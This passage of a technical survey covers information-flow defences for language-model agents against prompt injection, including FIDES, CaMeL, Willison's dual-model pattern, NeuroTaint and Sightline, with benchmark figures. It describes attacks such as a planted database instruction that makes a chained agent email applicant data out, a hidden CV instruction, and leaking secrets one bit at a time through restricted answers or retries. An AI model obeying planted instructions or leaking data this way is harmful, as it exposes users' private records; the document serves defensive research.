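Text can lose its label when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then pasted its summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and therefore trusted it, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the data out.

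FIDES also trusts the user's messages by default, so a chain of FIDES agents could fail in the same way unless each agent passed the labels on with the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two channels.

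Labels are also of little use if a tool call doesn't show what the agent is doing. A hospital can write a rule for a "send email" tool, but some browser agents work only through clicks and keystrokes, and the hospital can't use a rule about clicks to distinguish an email to Chen from a search. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce.

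### Labels in agent products

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have added such labels to several agent products, mostly as experimental features. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. It gives the example of an agent that handles bug reports. An instruction planted in a report may persuade the agent to open a file of passwords, which FIDES allows. But FIDES then labels the conversation private because it contains the file's contents, and blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment.

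Microsoft's documentation describes three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. Each tool that sends data out can have a maximum level. This is simpler than a list of readers, but it can't express the rules in Ada's case, where Bob may read only the record and Chen may read only the letter. Whichever document ranks higher, the person cleared for it can also read the other, and if the documents share a level, Bob and Chen can each read both.

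The framework's announcement and documentation give different defaults for a tool that a developer forgets to label. According to the announcement, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes it as secure. The untrusted default protects against injected instructions, but under either default, the framework would treat every patient's record as public if a hospital forgot to label its record system. Developers can run the framework with blocking turned off to see which calls it would have stopped.

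GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that keeps a context label and checks it before certain tool calls, but Microsoft says the setting does not yet cover all tools. GitHub can also attach labels to the data it supplies to other agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and from private repositories as private and trusted. Microsoft has published software that adds labels to tools whose makers do not supply them, and plans to propose a shared label format for the protocol.

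GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a different use of labels in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on a project's code and discussions. Each item gets an integrity level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has approved it. A project can let a code-review agent see only material that maintainers have already merged. The system removes anything below the chosen level before the model sees it, and GitHub logs each removal. But if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments still count as approved. The product also tracks secrecy labels on data from private repositories but does not yet enforce them, so integrity filtering cannot stop an agent from leaking one repository's data into another.

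## Why a model's data dependencies cannot be traced exactly

Label rules for ordinary programs rely on the program's text. The instruction `total := a + b` shows that total depends only on a and b, so a tracker joins their labels and ignores every other variable. A language model's answer doesn't show which parts of the conversation it depends on, so FIDES gives each answer the join of the labels of everything in the conversation. Costa and colleagues describe this rule as sound but possibly too conservative. *SPA* (2026), a later design for agents that handle a series of requests, still follows it for its quarantined model, which reads risky text and has no tools. That model's answer gets the join of its inputs' labels and the label of the context in which the agent made the query.

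### Why every word can affect every later word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, networks that move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads. For the token at position t, a head computes a score s(t, i) for every position i up to t, and turns the scores into weights:

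a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ exp(s(t, j)), summed over all positions j ≤ t

The head then adds up values computed from the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Each weight is computed with an exponential, which is never zero, so every earlier token contributes something. Some models have layers that use only recent tokens, but information from older tokens can still arrive through the tokens in between. If Ada's agent has read Bob's record, every word of its email to Chen may depend to some degree on every word of the record.

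*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that ignoring very small attention weights is unsafe, and its proofs were checked by computer. It also proves one safe rule, which is that a small change in a document cannot change the answer if no chain of attention leads from the document to the answer. But a transformer that has read the whole conversation almost always has such a chain, so the rule rules out few documents.

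Attention weights do not prove whether the model used a document. A head can give a token a large weight and then discard what it read, or another head can cancel its contribution. A token with a small weight can still affect the answer, because its content helps to set that weight. Suppose a head gives a test result most of its attention if the result is positive and almost none if it is negative. When Bob's result is negative, its weight is close to zero, yet the answer "no follow-up needed" depends on it. In the example that Xu and colleagues constructed, the weight is about two in a billion, but changing the input reverses the output. Fenton's program leaks information in the same way, through an assignment it skips.

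Their measurements suggest that such extreme cases are rare in practice. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 1,152 attention heads, they examined 11,746 inputs that had affected an answer. For each one, at least 11 heads gave the input 1% or more of their attention. These results cover one model and one collection of prompts, and they do not establish a cut-off that is safe for every input. Some newer models also replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text. An input there can erase earlier material from that summary without any head attending to the input.

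For a single query, the join of the input labels is usually close to accurate. Xu and colleagues studied model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. In an agent, though, the unnecessary labels accumulate from one step to the next and cause over-tainting, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. Some designs avoid this by keeping labelled text away from the model that plans the work. The alternative is to determine what an answer depended on.

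### Copies, paraphrases and decisions

Ada's agent can use Bob's record in ways that leave different evidence. It may copy a blood test result into an email digit for digit, which a text search would find. It may write that Bob "struggles to keep his sugar levels steady", which shares no phrase with the record. Or the diagnosis may lead it to open the diabetes charity's page instead of the epilepsy charity's, which leaves no text to compare.

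*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a model call as a channel whose capacity ranges from zero, where none of the input survives in the output, to full, where the input survives intact. Its taxonomy also separates prose, structured data, and executable output such as code, since the same content can cause different harm in each form. A translation of Bob's record preserves nearly all of its content and a count of its pages preserves almost none, but joining the input labels gives both outputs the same label.

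A common test for paraphrase compares the embeddings of two texts, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that this similarity does not reliably indicate leakage when the output is short or restructured. For example, answering "yes" to "Is Bob diabetic?" reveals his diagnosis, even though the word "yes" resembles nothing in his record. The paper's system first uses conservative taint tracking to collect every record that could have contributed to the output, then shows those records and the proposed output to a separate model. That model may answer only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal the records' contents. It can recognise paraphrases and coded references that a text search would miss, but it can also misjudge, and a tool call without arguments gives it little information to assess.

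### NeuroTaint's tests

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a detector called NeuroTaint that looks for all of these dependencies in the log of a finished run. Within a session, it works as follows:

1. When a source tool returns text, NeuroTaint adds a random marker to it. If the marker turns up in a later sink call, the agent copied the text.
2. If there is no marker, NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that the source and the sink call contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It reports a flow if this sequence is at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
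3. It compares embeddings of the two texts and reports a flow if their similarity is at least 0.60.
4. It repeats the comparison with small chunks of the source, because one planted sentence in a long web page barely affects the embedding of the whole page.
5. If none of these tests finds anything, it replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

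The last step is a counterfactual test of what would have happened without the source. Cai and colleagues' prompt instructs a model to predict the agent's behaviour from two versions of the history and to output a confidence estimate, which nobody has calibrated.

TaintBench, a benchmark built to evaluate NeuroTaint, has 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source's content reaches the sink or influences the decision to use it. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (the share of its reports that were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of real flows that it found). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a version of FIDES.

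| Main evidence for the flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Copied wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Paraphrase or delayed reuse | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Fragment of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision that left no text | 40 | 37 | 17 |

The comparison is weaker than the gap between the scores suggests. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, although they fixed the labels before comparing the detectors. A program that reported a flow in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, so the FIDES version did worse than such a program. It missed 92 flows, including six in which the exact marker reached the sink. Twenty-five of the misses came from scenarios that spanned several sessions or agents, and nine from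 sources that were trusted or unlabelled. The conservative join is unlikely to explain the other 58. If the labels are correct, a system that joins everything in a conversation cannot miss a verbatim copy, or any other use of a sink after the agent has read the source. On four frameworks, the FIDES version reported no flows in 80 scenarios, which suggests a problem with how the test recognised tools and the paths between them.

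The false alarms are better evidence against the join. The FIDES version flagged 94 of 140 ordinary scenarios in which a source and a sink both appeared but nothing passed between them, while NeuroTaint flagged one. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the output merely shared a topic. This weakness would matter a great deal in Ada's hospital, where everything her agent reads concerns Bob's condition. The evaluation also used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what Cai and colleagues call safe-control policies. If those policies covered the harmless scenarios, some of NeuroTaint's precision came from settings that already separated harmless cases from harmful ones.

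NeuroTaint and the FIDES version performed almost equally well on two older benchmarks, which score unsafe actions instead of data flows. Both had an F1 of 0.760 on ToolEmu. On the basic version of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.994 and the FIDES version 0.993.

FIDES checks each email before it is sent, so a flow it misses results in a disclosure. NeuroTaint examines the log afterwards, adding about a quarter of a second per run, and can alert Ada only after the agent has sent Chen something it shouldn't have. A hospital could reasonably use both, but NeuroTaint's higher score doesn't justify replacing FIDES's blocking rule with it.

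### Two documents with the same diagnosis

Suppose that Bob's record and the referral letter both say he has diabetes. Ada asks for advice that fits his condition, and the agent opens the diabetes charity's page with a tool that takes no arguments. The call has no text for the similarity tests to compare, so NeuroTaint moves to the counterfactual test and neutralises one source at a time. Whichever document is neutralised, the agent still gets the diagnosis from the other and opens the same page. The test therefore finds no dependence on either document, even though the agent needed at least one of them to choose the page.

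NeuroTaint has a rule for decisions that need two sources together, where removing either source changes the result. That rule doesn't fit duplicates, because removing either copy leaves the result unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that if a prompt contains two or more interchangeable copies of some content, removing any single copy has no effect, and only removing all of them can reveal the dependence.

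They also tested the effect of duplicates. They took prompts whose answers repeated a particular value, added two more copies of that value, and scored how well each method distinguished the original from an unrelated passage, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Across four models, the method that removes one passage at a time scored between 92.9 and 96.6 without the added copies and between 54.0 and 68.8 with them. Duplicates are common in real work. For example, a referral letter restates the patient's record, and an email thread quotes its earlier messages.

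One remedy is to test every combination of documents, but the number of runs doubles with each document added. Ten documents need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, and twenty need more than a million. The one-at-a-time test needs only 11 runs for ten documents, one with everything present and one for each removal. Also testing the removal of every pair would bring the total to 56, but would still miss a fact that appears in three documents. If the model's answers vary randomly, each combination needs several runs, because a changed answer may be due to chance.

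Even all 1,024 runs can miss a dependency. For example, an agent might send patients to the South clinic unless it learns that they are diabetic. Bob's record says he is not, so the agent chooses South, as it would if the record were missing. No removal changes the choice, but anyone who knows the rule can infer from it that Bob's record does not list diabetes. To find this dependency, a test would have to replace the record with a different one, and noninterference requires the choice to stay the same for every possible replacement. Xu and colleagues collected 84 cases in which one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. Removing the input identified fewer than half of these dependencies.

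### Regenerating the answer from fewer documents

A system can loosen a label safely without knowing exactly what influenced the original answer, if it discards that answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, the system looks for the messages that mattered, then has the model write a new answer from those messages alone. The new answer gets the join of those messages' labels.

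Siddiqui and colleagues tested the idea with documents placed in the prompt and with a model that predicts the next word partly by looking up similar passages in a store of text. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, their method did better than a baseline that used introspection to predict the label.

The looser label is justified because the program controls the second query and leaves Bob's record out of it. The new text can therefore contain information from the record only if one of the remaining messages does, and those messages carry their own labels. For example, if the agent's earlier notes drew on the record, they still have the record's label.

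The two-document example shows why regeneration matters. Suppose the agent opened the letter before the record, so the letter's copy in the conversation still has the readers {Ada, Chen}. The agent then wrote a summary that mentions the diagnosis, and a test classified one or both documents as irrelevant.

| Declared irrelevant | Keep the summary and loosen its label | Regenerate the summary without the document |
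|---|---|---|
| Record | Chen may receive details found only in the record | Chen receives only material from the letter |
| Record and letter | The diagnosis may go to anyone | The new summary lacks the diagnosis, so it may be useless but it is safe |

With regeneration, an error in the test makes the answer worse but doesn't make the label wrong. Duplicates help here, because the letter alone supplies the diagnosis in a form that Chen is allowed to read.

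Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object that the original search is slow. They report that a simple version may have to try every subset of the documents, and that an optimised version, which works with label levels, needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels. Their own system makes one estimate and enforces it:

1. A screener reads the conversation, which the program has divided into labelled regions, and picks out those relevant to the next step.
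2. The program joins the labels of the chosen regions. Call the result L.
3. It blanks out every region whose label may not flow to L, and keeps the rest.
4. The model writes its answer or tool call from what remains.
5. The program checks a tool call against the policy using L, and asks the user if the call fails.

One version of the screener asks another language model to name the relevant regions. The other has the agent write a preliminary answer, uses a small open model to measure the attention between that answer and each region, and passes the measurements to a trained classifier. Attention was a less reliable sign of real dependencies when Claude ran the agent than when GPT-4o did. On a scale from 0 to 1, 44% of the scores for real dependencies fell below 0.2 with Claude, compared with 14% with GPT-4o. The classifier was right in 81% of test cases.

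Zhong and colleagues argue that screening errors cannot compromise security, because the model never sees the blanked-out regions when it writes the final version. An 81% accuracy would be alarming if the system instead used the classifier to relabel finished text. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their system stopped every attack that violated the policy. In the attack tests, it lost less than 1% of completed tasks with the model-based screener and 3% with the attention-based one. Without attacks, it lost 10% and 7.4% respectively.

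They also wrote 37 tasks about shopping, flights and payments to test for accidental leaks. The model-based screener asked for unnecessary confirmation in three of them, compared with 11 for a system that always asks. In four tasks, the screener went ahead without private data that the task needed. On banking tasks, the attention-based screener raised the average cost from about 1.5 to 2.8 cents and the average time from 4.4 to 8.7 seconds. The model-based screener cost slightly more.

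The security argument covers the text of an answer but only partly covers the decision to act. Suppose Ada asks the agent to write to Chen about the referral and to take Bob's record into account if it mentions a drug allergy. The screener must read the record to decide whether it is relevant. If it finds an allergy, it keeps the record, and the system stops to ask Ada. Otherwise, it drops the record, and the system sends the email immediately. Chen could infer from the email's quick arrival that the record lists no allergy, even though the email contains nothing from the record. Explicit secrecy allows this implicit flow, which noninterference forbids.

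Regeneration works when the permitted documents are enough for the task. The agent can rewrite Thursday's meeting reminder without the record, and it can summarize the letter from its own text. It cannot assess whether the referral fits Bob's medical history without reading that history, so the assessment has to keep the record's label unless an authorized person releases it. Regeneration also cannot undo an action that has already taken effect, such as a web search that sent Bob's diagnosis to an outside server.

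### Labels with quantities and error rates

A system could keep an answer and attach an estimate of how much it depends on each input, instead of regenerating it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among the possible solutions to label explosion, along with measuring the effect of changing inputs and studying the model's internal mechanisms. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, an older field that measures leaks in bits.

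Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure a passage's influence by adding small random changes U, with variance τ, to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model. They then ask how much the next token Y reveals about those changes. The exact quantity is the mutual information between U and Y, which is impractical to compute for a large model, so they prove a bound on it:

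mutual information of U and Y ≤ ½ log det(1 + τM) + o(τ)

The matrix M describes how strongly small changes to the passage affect the model's output probabilities, 1 is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. In one example, an agent screens job applicants for a role that requires five years of experience. An applicant with two years hides an instruction in their CV telling the agent to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The estimated influence on the recommendation is 82 bits for the hidden instruction, 27 for the hiring criteria and 16 for neutral text.

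These figures can help find the passage responsible, but they don't measure how much data leaked. They describe tiny numerical changes around one prompt, not what a reader of the recommendation learns about the CV. A limit in bits would also be a poor privacy rule on its own, since one bit can reveal whether Bob has diabetes. Štorek and colleagues use the scores mainly to rank parts of the prompt, then give that ranking as evidence to a small language model, which makes the final decision.

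The bound is also least informative when the model is sure of its answer. If the agent is almost certain to write "North" because Bob is diabetic, a tiny change to the record leaves "North" almost certain, so the measured influence is close to zero, even though replacing the record with a healthy patient's would change the answer to "South". Xu and colleagues proved that this can happen and found that it matters in practice. In about a fifth of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gives one token more than 99% probability. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the bit-based measure scored between 49.2 and 65.0 in its original form and between 62.5 and 75.3 when summed over 32 tokens, where guessing would score 50.

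The researchers' own tool, Sightline, estimates dependencies with a stated error rate instead of tracing them exactly. It records how strongly each attention head attends to each input, and a statistical model trained on labelled examples converts these measurements into a score for each input. To choose a cut-off, the researchers take one real dependency from each of about 1,000 project families and sort the scores. With 1,000 scores and a 1% error rate, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score, and the tool drops the label of any input that scores below it. If a new call comes from the same population as those used to set the cut-off, the chance that the tool wrongly drops the label of a real dependency is at most 10 in 1,001.

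With this setting, Sightline removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels on four models and missed about 1% of real dependencies. It scored at least 99.0 on the duplicated passages on which one-at-a-time removal failed. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and an open model can be used in place of a closed one whose internals are unavailable. This result is the best evidence so far that examining a model's internals can narrow down which inputs it used. The error rate is measured against the judgements of three language models, which assessed whether each output reflected each input.

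The 1% miss rate is also an average. In a separate test, the tool was set to miss 5% of dependencies but missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth of outputs, where short decisions such as the choice of a clinic tend to fall. Misses also become more likely as an agent makes more calls. If it makes 100 independent calls with one real dependency each, a 1% miss rate gives a 63% chance of losing at least one label.

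A monitor's accuracy on ordinary prompts may not hold against an attacker, because planted instructions don't come from the same population. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which a monitor that is right 99% of the time fails. When Xu and colleagues tested Sightline in an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let none of the test attacks through, but someone who had studied the tool might choose different attacks. An auditor deciding which of a thousand logged emails to read first can tolerate such errors, since a wrong estimate only delays a discovery. If the same estimate decides whether an email may leave the hospital, an error could send Bob's record to someone who isn't authorized to read it.

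## Keeping labelled text out of the planning model

If the model that wrote an agent's plan never read a document, nobody has to estimate how the document influenced the plan. For many tasks, the model doesn't need to read the document. An agent can forward a letter without knowing its contents, as long as it knows which letter to send and to whom.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them. If Ada asks for a summary of her latest email, the following happens:

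1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches it but gives the privileged model only the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model requests a quarantined query, "Summarise this: $VAR1".
4. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model replies "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2", and the controller inserts the summary on Ada's screen.

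An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool. Willison still described the solution as "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade Ada to paste private data into a website the attacker controls.

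Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another gap in 2025. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the plan the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

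### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. If Ada asked the agent to find a specialist's address in an email and send a reminder, the program would look roughly like this:

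```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find the specialist's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet on Thursday")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each variable came from and who may read it. The address comes from the email, so it inherits the email's labels. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks whether the policy accepts that recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask Ada.

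The division also helps with privacy. The company that supplies the planning model receives Ada's request but none of the documents, so the hospital could plan with a powerful cloud model and read patient records with a smaller model on its own machines. However, someone at the hospital has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden.

CaMeL's planning model writes the program before it sees any data. The program can contain tests, such as "if the balance exceeds this amount", but the model has to anticipate every branch. Garby and colleagues found that a program can also let the data determine which tools it calls. When they asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. In two runs with policy checks turned off, the loop carried out an attacker's instructions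 from the file. The checks on tool calls are therefore still necessary even when the text is hidden from the planning model.

### Variables in FIDES

FIDES hides data from the planner only if adding it to the conversation would make the context label more restrictive. When a tool returns a result, the software checks this by comparing the label of each part with the context label. It stores each part that must be hidden in a variable, together with its label, and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might see an email's timestamp, for example, but only a variable name in place of the body.

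The planner can use the name as an argument in a later tool call. Just before the tool runs, the software replaces the name with the stored text, which keeps its own label. A call can therefore be trusted even if one of its arguments is not. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the rule for sending messages requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message.

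If the planner needs something from a hidden document, it can query a quarantined model or open the variable that holds the document. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of the variables the model read. Opening the variable puts its text into the conversation and raises the context label, as in the simple loop. CaMeL has no equivalent of opening a variable. This step lets FIDES adapt its plan to what it finds, but the higher context label places tighter limits on what it can do next.

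### Ada's request with variables

Suppose Ada's hospital uses FIDES, hides both untrusted and confidential text from the planning model, and enforces the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules. For an email, it applies the trusted-action rule to the call and the recipient but not to the body.

The agent fetches the web page, Bob's record and the referral letter, but the planner receives only the names #page, #record and #letter. The conversation stays public and trusted, so the letter keeps its own reader set, {Ada, Chen}, even though the agent opened it after the record. A quarantined model summarises all three documents and stores the result as #summary, which is untrusted and has the reader set {Ada}. When the planner tries to send #summary to Chen, the call passes the trusted-action rule because Ada chose the recipient and the planner has received nothing untrusted, but it fails the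 permitted-flow rule because Chen may not read the record.

Ada's original request therefore still fails, as it should, but she can now do more in the same conversation after the agent has fetched all three documents.

| Ada's request | Simple loop | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Remind Chen about Thursday's meeting | blocked | allowed |
| Send Chen a summary of the letter | blocked | allowed |
| Send Chen a summary of the letter and the web page | blocked | allowed |
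| Send Chen a summary of all three documents | blocked | blocked |
| Write to the address given on the web page | blocked | blocked |
| Ask Chen to call if Bob's record lists a drug allergy | blocked | blocked |
| Book whatever tests the web page recommends | blocked | blocked |

The summary that includes the web page may be wrong, because a line planted in the page can still mislead the quarantined model. If the hospital can't accept that risk, it can require the email body to be trusted too, but the third request will then fail.

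The last four requests fail for different reasons. Chen isn't allowed to read the record, so the full summary would break the rule that protects Bob. The address on the web page could belong to an attacker, which is the problem CaMeL was designed to solve. The allergy request would require the planner to learn something from the record before deciding whether to write to Chen, and the request for tests would require it to follow instructions written by a stranger.

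These results depend on hiding confidential text from the planning model. In their tests, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the policy checks to protect confidentiality. With that setup, Bob's record would go straight into the conversation because it is trusted, and the agent could no longer send Chen even the meeting reminder.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

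Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed plan solves it whatever the documents say. Let D be the set of possible contents of the agent's data, and let t(d) be the set of plans that solve task t when the contents are d. A plan here is a sequence of tool calls with a final reply, ignoring model queries. The task is data-independent if

⋂ t(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

which means that at least one plan works in every case. Forwarding an email is data-independent. So is summarising it and forwarding the summary, if a quarantined model writes the summary and the planner handles only its name. The allergy request is data-dependent, because the agent should write to Chen for some records and not for others.

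By their classification, about a fifth of the 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark are data-dependent, but the share varies widely.

| AgentDojo environment | Fixed plan | Fixed plan with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Longer jobs are likely to be data-dependent. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that designs that plan everything in advance are poorly suited to software engineering, because a programming agent has to keep reading test results and changing its approach.

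### Answers with a fixed set of options

A planner can learn something from a document without reading it if the quarantined model has to choose its answer from a short list. Willison's original proposal already allowed this for sorting text into fixed categories. FIDES uses constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any output that doesn't fit a given format. Costa and colleagues describe how an agent could check three emails for a meeting request and put the meeting in a calendar:

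1. The agent fetches the emails into a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner opens this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the calendar entry from that variable without seeing the details.

A planted line in an email can cause a false yes, but it can't give the planner a new instruction.

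Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents on this principle, for shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs. The quarantined model may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no answers, choices from a fixed list, or short collections of these. The bug-fixing agent receives the bug's location (file and line number) and type, but not the text of the bug report. None of the attacks on the protected agents succeeded. False information can still get through, and Jacob and colleagues do not count it among the attacks they try to prevent. For example, their shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, and a dishonest reviewer can earn a high score.

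### How much a restricted answer can carry

An answer chosen from N options carries at most log₂ N bits. A yes/no answer carries 1 bit and a choice of eight carries 3. A series of k answers has Nᵏ possible combinations, so its capacity is

k × log₂ N bits

A choice among eight options can carry 3 bits, so twenty such choices can carry 60 bits, enough for a ten-character password made of letters and digits. Each review in the shopping agent can carry almost 7 bits, so twenty can carry about 138.

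Restricting answers limits both how far a stranger's text can steer the agent and how much of a confidential record can get out, though not equally. Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers because they can't contain an instruction in words. But a patient number is itself a whole number, so a single answer of that type could disclose it in full.

FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label. It orders types by capacity, from yes/no at the bottom, through a choice from a list, to free text at the top. A policy can accept low-capacity answers that it would otherwise refuse. In the allergy request, such an exception would allow the email to be sent, and Chen would learn one bit about Bob's record from receiving it.

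These labels don't record how many answers the planner has received. The join of two yes/no types is still yes/no, so twenty answers get the same type as one. An agent could ask about each digit of Bob's patient number, and every answer would pass the policy. Costa and colleagues note that the loop could also keep the history of the agent's actions and check rules about it. That would make a running total possible, but FIDES doesn't include one.

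CaMeL has a similar weakness in the software around its interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop prompts the model to try again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak up to one bit, and Garby and colleagues point out that the loop can repeat until the whole secret has leaked. A limit on the total leakage would have to cover the entire run, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no language for such rules.

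Some designs from 2026 do track how much information they release. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests a budget for answers written from private documents with help from a cloud model. It measures use of the budget in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Without a budget, the system revealed a planted secret code in response to 46 of 48 questions that tried to extract it. With a budget of 16 nats, it never revealed the code. The median answer used 10 nats, so the limit had little effect on the quality of ordinary short answers, but step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems used between 52 and 72 nats.

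A tight disclosure budget also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. *MNC* (2026) limits the total that one agent may disclose to others over a series of messages. As the researchers relaxed this budget, task success rose from 42.1% to 56.7%, and leakage to the strongest attacker they tested rose from 1.2% to 4.8%. Doubling the budget again increased leakage to 6.2% without completing more tasks. Some tasks couldn't be done with restricted messages, so the system passed them to a trusted intermediary. On tasks that needed private evidence, it then succeeded 80.4% of the time and exposed forbidden information in 1.6% of cases. Sharing everything raised success to 86.5% but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases.

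### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo can also test security by planting instructions in the data an agent reads. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attack in the same environment. They used an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has, and averaged the results over five runs. The table below shows the number of successful attacks with GPT-4o.

| Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
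|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 152 | 0 |
| Variables that the planner can never open | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The benchmark counted three attacks against FIDES as successful with checks on. Costa and colleagues excluded these after reading the transcripts, along with similar cases for the other planners. In some excluded cases, the benchmark had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. In others, the attack only added a sentence to the agent's reply, such as a recommendation to visit a particular place. The policies don't try to prevent such additions.

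The simple loop is as secure as FIDES once the checks are on, so variables are worth using only if they let the agent complete more tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Simple loop, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |

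With checks on, FIDES gained 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. With checks off, the extra machinery lowered results by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. The paper's summary of findings omits that the 6.3-point figure applies only to o1. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the simple loop even with checks on, at 41% against 73% with GPT-4o and 68% against 75% with o1.

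The scores also include some lucky guesses. In one banking task, the agent must change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to amounts and dates but not descriptions, flagged a large payment as suspicious, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. The results also don't measure how well typed answers work, because the tested version of FIDES left them out. Costa and colleagues considered them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

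Newer models use variables better. Kolluri and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2026 and counted only tasks completed without human approval. The simple loop with labels completed 43.4%, FIDES 57.1% and their own system, Prudentia, 72.7%. Prudentia enforces the same rules as FIDES, but it shows the planner the rules and labels and requires it to justify opening a variable. Prudentia costs more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for the simple loop.

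Prudentia also blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse websites, without needing any approvals. All of WASP's legitimate tasks were data-independent, such as upvoting a post or adding a comment, so the planner never had to read what other users had written.

### CaMeL and ELBA

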